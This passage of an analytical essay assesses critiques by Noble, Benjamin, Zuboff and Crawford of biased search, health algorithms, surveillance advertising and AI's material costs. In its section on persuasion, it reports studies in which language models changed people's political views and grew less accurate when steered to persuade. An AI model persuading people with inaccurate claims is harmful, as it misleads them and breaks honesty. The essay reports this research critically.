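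The same audit partly supports Google's claim to have improved. The results for "Black girls" were no longer sexualised, and terms for ethnic groups such as "Black" had relatively few sexual associations in the unpaid results. Sexualisation now varied by nationality instead. The evidence is stronger for the ads than for the unpaid results, where the researchers measured how closely each group's name was associated with words about sex and appearance. In the Irish data, "Luxembourger" had the highest ratio of such words among the 20 terms they list, which suggests that the measure is noisy.

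Urman and Makhortykh also tested for a link between paid and unpaid results, which bears on Noble's claim about advertisers. In the American data, sites that advertised supplied 2.9 per cent of the unpaid links on queries with ads and 2.3 per cent on other queries. The Irish data showed no significant difference. The American gap doesn't show that buying ads improves a site's ranking, because a dating site has reason to advertise on searches where it already ranks well.

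DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) found a similar pattern by nationality in image search. It analyzed more than 20,000 images and websites, using Google's own image-analysis software to rate the pictures. Searches for Brazilian, Thai or Ukrainian women were more likely than searches for American women to return images that the software classed as "racy."

Other researchers examined how software describes or depicts people. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021), in *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, submitted more than 40,000 photographs of faces to Google's search-by-image tool, which gave white men more varied and positive labels than it gave women and nonwhite people. Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, used 200 automated browsers to search six engines for pictures of artificial intelligence. Many of the pictures were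 abstract, but those that suggested a race almost always showed white people or white robots. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) documents that the image generator Stable Diffusion produces both stereotypes named in the title.

Google fixed the searches that attracted publicity, but the same mechanism continued to produce similar associations in other queries and products. Most of these audits date from 2020 and 2021, so they do not show how Google's systems or the newest image generators behave now.

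### The New Jim Code

Benjamin's concept, the New Jim Code, covers much more than search. The name refers to Jim Crow, the system of laws and customs that segregated Black Americans until the 1960s, and to the legal scholar Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, which argued that an officially colour-blind justice system hides and excuses the disproportionate imprisonment of Black people. To count as part of the New Jim Code, a technology must reproduce existing inequalities, and people must promote and see it as more objective or progressive than the discriminatory systems of the past. The second condition excludes open discrimination, such as a "whites only" sign.

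Benjamin divides the New Jim Code into four forms, which Graeff quotes her describing in *Race After Technology book review*. One form, engineered inequity, explicitly works to amplify hierarchies of race, class and gender. According to the reviewer Hannah Robbins Hopkins, one of Benjamin's examples is a social credit system, which scores people on their conduct and can restrict what low scorers may do.

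Default discrimination arises when designers ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. Bonhomme (2020), in *Discriminatory data*, retells Benjamin's example of a Black woman whom Google Maps directed to "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The woman joked in a tweet that she then knew no Black engineers worked there. The joke illustrates the problem, but an X misread as a Roman numeral is weak evidence about a company's staff. Predictive policing, which Benjamin discusses in the same chapter, is a more serious case.

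Coded exposure makes some people too visible and others not visible enough. Film manufacturers calibrated colour film on white models, so it distorted dark skin. Surveillance cameras now watch dark-skinned people disproportionately. Technological benevolence describes products that are presented as fixing a social bias but may extend it. Supporters of electronic monitoring present it as a humane alternative to jail, because the wearer can live at home and work. Benjamin sees it as an extension of the prison into everyday life. Both descriptions can be true, and they don't settle whether a defendant should prefer a monitor to jail.

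Noble explains discrimination mostly through a business model, so she proposes changing who owns search engines and how they earn money. Benjamin's New Jim Code requires neither a profit motive nor racist intent, and it can include a public agency's well-meant reform. Hopkins quotes Benjamin's view that "lack of intention" to harm is no alibi. Benjamin is right about responsibility, because a company that learns its product causes racial harm ought to fix it, whatever it intended. Intention still matters when choosing a remedy, since a careless designer may welcome a correction that a bigoted one would resist.

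### A test case from health care

A few months after Benjamin's book came out, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) published an unusually good test of her idea, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose chronically ill patients for a programme with specially trained nurses and extra appointments. Race was not an input. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which its designers used as a proxy for need. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is a common proxy because it sums up a patient's needs efficiently and many data sets already contain it.

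Providers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. If two patients have equally severe diabetes, but a year's care costs $8,000 for the white patient and $5,000 for the Black patient, a model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the white patient higher for extra help. Predicting cost more accurately would not help, because the error comes from using cost to measure illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would raise the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

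The case strongly supports the first half of Benjamin's definition, because a tool that did not use race reproduced a racial inequality on a large scale without anyone needing to intend it. The study provides less evidence for the second half, because it measured scores and illnesses rather than what doctors believed about the tool.

It also shows that some of these harms have a technical remedy. The researchers built alternative versions that predicted health instead of cost. According to Benjamin, a version based on the number and severity of patients' chronic illnesses would identify twice as many Black patients for the programme. Hospitals would not have to spend equally first, nor would doctors have to lose their prejudices, for that change to be made.

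In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary in the same issue of Science, Benjamin praised the study for finding the exact mechanism but objected to some of its language. Black patients do not "cost less", she wrote, "so much as they are valued less". Others speak of Black patients' lack of trust, but she pointed to the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness. She asked readers to imagine that Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to a segregated ward at Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 and died of cancer, had instead been assessed by a cost-based algorithm. In this scenario, the algorithm underestimates her needs, the hospital sends her home, and she still dies. Benjamin wants tools that examine how institutions produce risk, rather than tools that score individuals.

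She is right that a better target does not close the gap in spending. A Black patient who misses the programme will still get less care than an equally sick white patient. But the repair should not be delayed, because it helps people who are ill now. Her point about enforcement is stronger. Facebook's policies forbade racial exclusion in housing ads, but investigators found that the company kept approving, within minutes, ads that excluded African Americans. A technical remedy also depends on someone finding the fault and making the owner act. Obermeyer and colleagues could find this one because, unlike most researchers, they had access to the algorithm and its training data.

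### Examples, breadth and the American focus

Both authors argue largely from striking examples. Jackson Longworth, in a generally admiring review for Science & Technology Studies, notes that Benjamin calls her book a "field guide" and admits she is more interested in connections than comparisons. Examples can show that a harm occurs and how it works, but not how common it is or whether the technology did worse than the people it replaced.

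Christian defends Noble's reliance on her own searches as autoethnography, a method that treats the researcher's experience as evidence, and thinks it suits a medium that shows each user something different. He adds that she searched for white, Asian, Latina and American Indian girls and found problems in those results too. Those searches were still few, and she chose them herself. A better defence is that later researchers learned from case studies what to count. Urman and Makhortykh explicitly designed their audit to extend Noble's work.

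The breadth of the New Jim Code is harder to defend. It covers both designers who ignore race, which may result in default discrimination, and designers who try to correct for it, which may be technological benevolence. Coded exposure likewise includes both cameras that fail to register dark skin and cameras that watch dark-skinned people too closely. Longworth replies that the New Jim Code is a "shapeshifter", so each remedy has to fit the form it takes. This helps explain why Benjamin offers few general recommendations, but it leaves unclear what would count as a counterexample.

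A stricter version of the concept would compare each technology with what it replaced and apply the name only if racial inequality stayed the same or grew. On present evidence, the Allegheny tool would not qualify, because it narrowed the racial gap in screening decisions. Judging the cost algorithm would still require comparing it with how hospitals chose patients before.

Longworth also observes that most of Benjamin's cases are American and that Benjamin mainly discusses Black Americans as a group. Concentrating on one country lets Benjamin trace a design back to a particular history of segregation. But American racial categories do not always fit the evidence from elsewhere. In Urman and Makhortykh's audit, the queries that drew the most ads in both countries included those about Ukrainian and Russian women, most of whom Americans would call white. The international trade in brides explains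 those ads better than the legacy of Jim Crow does, and it fits Noble's account of advertising better than her account of race.

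## Data, labour and minerals as raw material: Zuboff and Crawford

Noble blames advertising for much of what Google showed about Black girls. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff argues that advertising started a new economic order in which companies treat human experience as raw material. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford also counts minerals, energy and labour as raw materials, and visits the places they come from.

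### From spare data to predictions for sale

Google uses some data about its users to improve its search engine. If many people correct the same misspelling, for example, it can offer everyone the right spelling. But a search also leaves a record of when and where somebody typed it, how they phrased it and which results they ignored. Zuboff calls these leftover data behavioural surplus once a company uses them for prediction. In her account, Google made little use of them until the dotcom crash of 2000 left its investors impatient for profit. Its engineers then began to estimate which users would click on which ads.

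Google earns more when it predicts clicks more accurately. Advertisers typically pay it only for clicks, so an ad is worth roughly the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability of a click. A $2 bid with a 1 per cent chance of a click is worth 2 cents each time the ad appears, while a $1 bid with a 3 per cent chance is worth 3 cents. Google therefore earns more from the lower bidder, provided its estimates are right. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff sees the users of a free service as only an input, and predictions about them as the product (The Intercept, 2019). Her view differs from the common criticism that the users themselves are the product.

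She then argues that competition pushes firms to collect as much data as they can, and then to look for more varied data from phones, cars and household devices. Eventually they find that the surest prediction is one they help to bring about, so they start to intervene in what people do. Naughton (2019) took the title *'The goal is to automate us'* from her description of this last step.

The result is instrumentarian power, which shapes behaviour through networked devices, without force or persuasion. Unlike a totalitarian state, which terrorises people into believing what it wants, an instrumentarian company does not care what people believe, as long as they do what its customers have paid for.

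Zuboff's clearest example is Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game whose players walk through real streets to catch cartoon creatures. Its maker, Niantic, had started inside Google. Businesses could pay Niantic to turn their premises into places players would want to visit, and some paid per visit, much as advertisers pay Google per click. McDonald's signed up about 3,000 restaurants in Japan.

The game shows how a company can sell visits by its users, but it is weak evidence that the company controls their behaviour. Players knew that the game would send them somewhere, and they could stop playing whenever they liked. A café that offers a free biscuit also changes where people walk. Unlike the café, Niantic could measure the visits and charge for them, and many players did not know that anyone was paying.

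### How far a platform can steer people

Zuboff relies on two Facebook experiments to show that platforms can change behaviour on a large scale. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Of two much smaller groups, one saw the reminder without the pictures and the other saw no reminder. The researchers checked millions of users against public voting records and published the results in Nature in 2012. The reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, or about four voters per 1,000 users, while the one without them had no measurable effect. Counting people whose friends had seen the message, the researchers estimated 340,000 extra votes, about 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population.

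In the second experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012 without telling them. When it hid some of their friends' positive posts, users' own posts contained one fewer positive word per thousand, a drop of about a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

Small effects can still matter across millions of people. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If Facebook showed a voting reminder only to one party's supporters, it might decide a race that close, and outsiders would struggle to find out. This is a good reason to regulate platforms, but influencing a close election is far from automating people's behaviour. Neither experiment used behavioural surplus to choose a message for each person. They show that a company could influence people by controlling what they see on a screen, without predicting their behaviour.

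More recent studies directly test whether personal data makes persuasion more effective. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. The models tried to change their minds across 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models had the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, while others also had nine further details, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

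The models seem to be more persuasive than people because they can produce more information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points further. It also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

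Machines can therefore change people's minds, but Zuboff's explanation gets little support, because a company can achieve most of the effect without personal data. The trade-off with accuracy is more worrying. In the 2025 study, 62 per cent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

Zuboff could answer that nine details are far less than Google can learn from years of searches and locations, and that her concern is behaviour, not opinions. Both points are fair, and a test with such records would be more informative. But these volunteers had agreed to talk to a machine about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would do so for long outside a study.

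### Surveillance or ordinary profit

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, attacked Zuboff's theory in The Baffler in 2019. *Capitalism's new clothes* (2021), a summary from Mexico's national university, UNAM, sets out his case. Zuboff's book can be read modestly, as a description of how Google and Facebook harm their users' autonomy, or boldly, as a claim that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, with its own laws. Morozov finds no proof of the bold claim, only a circular argument that surveillance capitalists act as they do because surveillance capitalism requires it.

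Morozov offers a simpler explanation, that technology companies, like other companies, want long-term profit. They collect data when it helps them to grow, beat competitors or shift costs on to others. Uber does not depend on advertising, and it lost billions of dollars a year while trying to outlast its rivals. Amazon uses data from its Kindle readers both to recommend books and to sell ads, so it fits neither Zuboff's good model nor her bad one. Morozov adds that his theory could easily accommodate a move from targeted ads to cloud computing or AI. Investment has since moved heavily towards AI, which supports his theory, although advertising still pays for much of it at Google and Meta.

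Rob Lucas takes a similar approach in *The Surveillance Business*, a review for New Left Review that connects the book with Zuboff's earlier hopes for business. In *The Support Economy* (2002), she and James Maxmin had expected a new kind of company to prosper by serving each customer's needs. This history helps explain why she treats Google's model as a wrong turn for capitalism rather than a normal result of it. Lucas also points out that Barack Obama's campaigns had pioneered data-driven targeting, but that it alarmed the establishment only after Donald Trump and the Brexit campaign used it.

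Another objection, from Morozov, is that Zuboff draws her main conclusions from the statements of technology executives, who have reason to exaggerate what their products can do. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel gave the name "criti-hype" to this habit of accepting a company's boasts and turning them into warnings.

The novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow had made a similar argument on his site Pluralistic, in *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020). He shares Zuboff's alarm but does not believe that Big Tech has built a "mind-control ray". If the dominant search engine gives wrong answers, people will believe them because it is dominant. Lock-in gives companies power too. Apple alone decides which apps can run on an iPhone, so the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected users' privacy. Doctorow's remedy is to break up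 monopolies.

In another post on Pluralistic, he says the evidence that surveillance advertising works is thin, and notes that Procter & Gamble saw no drop in sales when it cut $100 million a year from its online advertising. That example is also weak evidence, because it covers only one company, whose household brands are already famous. But Google can profit from predictions that don't work as long as advertisers think they do, and collecting the data invades people's privacy either way.

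Zuboff came closest to a reply in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy* (2022). She agrees that a few companies dominate, but argues that antitrust law considers only their economic power. Companies that trade in human behaviour also take over functions of government, she says, so she wants to abolish that trade. She had warned in her book that a break-up might merely replace two surveillance capitalists with ten.

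This is a good answer to Doctorow's remedy, since smaller companies could collect the same data, but it does not address his doubts about mind control. One of Zuboff's new examples even supports him. During the pandemic, she writes, Apple and Google used their control of digital infrastructure to make democratic governments give way. This is an example of lock-in, which requires no prediction of behaviour. She now also counts Apple among the surveillance capitalists, though Morozov read her book as presenting the company as the promise of something better.

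Morozov also asks why Amazon's monitoring of customers through a voice assistant should matter more than how hard it drives its warehouse workers. Crawford devotes a chapter of her book to those workers.

### Extraction

Crawford's example of mineral extraction is Silver Peak, a small town in Nevada where a mining company pumps up salty water and leaves it to evaporate in large ponds until it can recover the lithium. Phones, laptops and electric cars all need lithium for their batteries, and the cars use much more of it. The ponds therefore illustrate the material demands of modern technology in general better than those of AI.

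To examine labour, Crawford visits an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where software sets the pace and workers wear supports on their knees and wrists. AI supervises these workers, but they do not build it. Others in the book do help build it, such as people who label images for a few cents each. In *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, a spring 2026 conversation in Harvard Design Magazine, Crawford goes further and calls everything people contribute to AI systems unpaid labour. That stretches the word too far. Someone whose holiday photographs end up in a training set may have a legitimate complaint, but it is different from that of a worker with an injured wrist.

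Crawford's example of data as raw material is a set of police mug shots that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology shares with researchers who test face recognition. Nobody asked the people in the pictures for permission. The comparison with mining is imperfect because copying a photograph leaves the original intact, whereas mining lithium removes it from the ground. But the person in the photograph loses control over how it is used.

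Crawford also criticises the labels that developers attach to data. ImageNet, an influential collection of millions of pictures, sorted people into categories that included insults. Its makers later removed more than half of the categories for people. Crawford objects equally to software meant to read emotions from faces, since people scowl for many reasons besides anger. In 2025 the European Union banned the use of such software in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

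### Energy and water

*Atlas of AI* quotes a 2019 estimate that developing a single language model could emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. Google engineers later calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high for that model. The book also repeats a forecast that data centres' demand for electricity would grow about fifteenfold by 2030, which implied an increase from roughly 200 terawatt-hours a year in the 2010s to about 3,000.

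Current figures are lower but still show rapid growth. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The agency expects them to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The 2030 total would be around 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

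In the spring conversation, Crawford said the IEA expected AI to use as much energy as Japan within two years. The comparison is right for Japan's electricity use, about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, but Japan's total energy use is several times larger. The November projection also covers all data centres, and reaches that level in 2030 rather than 2028.

Crawford's claims about the size of individual projects are better supported. She told Harvard Design Magazine that she could not have imagined such rapid growth when she wrote the book. She put spending on data centres at $450 billion in 2025 and a projected $680 billion in 2026. The Stratos Project, a data centre planned for rural Utah, would need about 9 gigawatts, twice the electricity the whole state uses now.

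The buildings have also become less permanent. Companies put servers in tents or disused warehouses, bring in generators on trucks and replace the chips after three or four years. Crawford compares the industry to hermit crabs, which move to a bigger shell and leave the old one behind. In South Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI could not get enough power from the grid, so it brought in gas turbines that emit nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde. The neighbourhood is historically Black and already had high rates of childhood asthma, so worldwide averages don't help in judging the turbines' effect there.

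Opposition has also grown. By Crawford's count, local activists had stopped or delayed 25 major American data centre projects. She thinks people protest against data centres partly because they can see them, whereas the software at work is much harder to resist.

Crawford calls the effects of the industry's water use "ongoing and very serious" and says the industry is campaigning to dispute them. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used only 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, but this covers cooling and leaves out the water that power stations use. The IEA, which includes power stations, estimated in 2025 that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres a year, which is still well under a tenth of one per cent of the fresh water people withdraw worldwide.

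The global share is therefore tiny, but a data centre takes its water from a particular place. In Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago in Chile, data centres, including one of Google's, have drawn cooling water from local wetlands. Marina Otero Verzier, an architect who worked with residents and spoke alongside Crawford, says researchers learned what the centres consumed from environmental reports, which the companies had to file because they stored diesel for backup generators. The government then raised the diesel threshold for filing above the amount data centres keep, so the public now depends on what companies choose to disclose.

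### "Neither artificial nor intelligent"

When Crawford went to Chile to support the campaign, the newspaper Las Últimas Noticias put a line from her book on its front page: artificial intelligence is "neither artificial nor intelligent". The line contains two claims, one about what AI depends on and one about what it can do.

The mines, warehouses and mug shots that Crawford describes support her claim that AI is material. It depends on minerals, fuel and a great deal of human work, which the word "cloud" makes easy to forget. But this doesn't show that AI isn't artificial. "Artificial" only means made by people, and things people make, such as artificial lakes, can still consist of natural materials.

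The second claim, from Crawford's book, is that AI systems cannot discern anything without extensive training or rules and rewards that people have set. This was a useful warning in 2021 against mistaking fluent text for understanding, but it is now wrong as a guide to what AI can do. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was settled by a proof made with AI. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the number of calculations grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). The systems could not have copied these answers from their training data, because nobody had found them yet.

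O'Neil also expressed doubts about automation in her July 2026 interview. The proofs are a weaker answer to her, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof but cannot check most of the decisions she writes about in this way. An AI that proves theorems may still judge teachers or parents poorly, and its mistakes there would be much harder to detect. Her doubts remain reasonable for such decisions, but they do not support a general belief that machines can only do routine work.

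Defenders of Crawford's line can still say that intelligence requires consciousness or purposes of one's own, which a proof does not demonstrate, and that the systems learned from centuries of human mathematics. They can also keep her political point that talk of intelligent machines distracts from the companies that decide where to use them. But on any of these readings, the line is no longer a guide to what AI will be unable to do, since the elite debaters lost to a chatbot whether or not it understood the argument.
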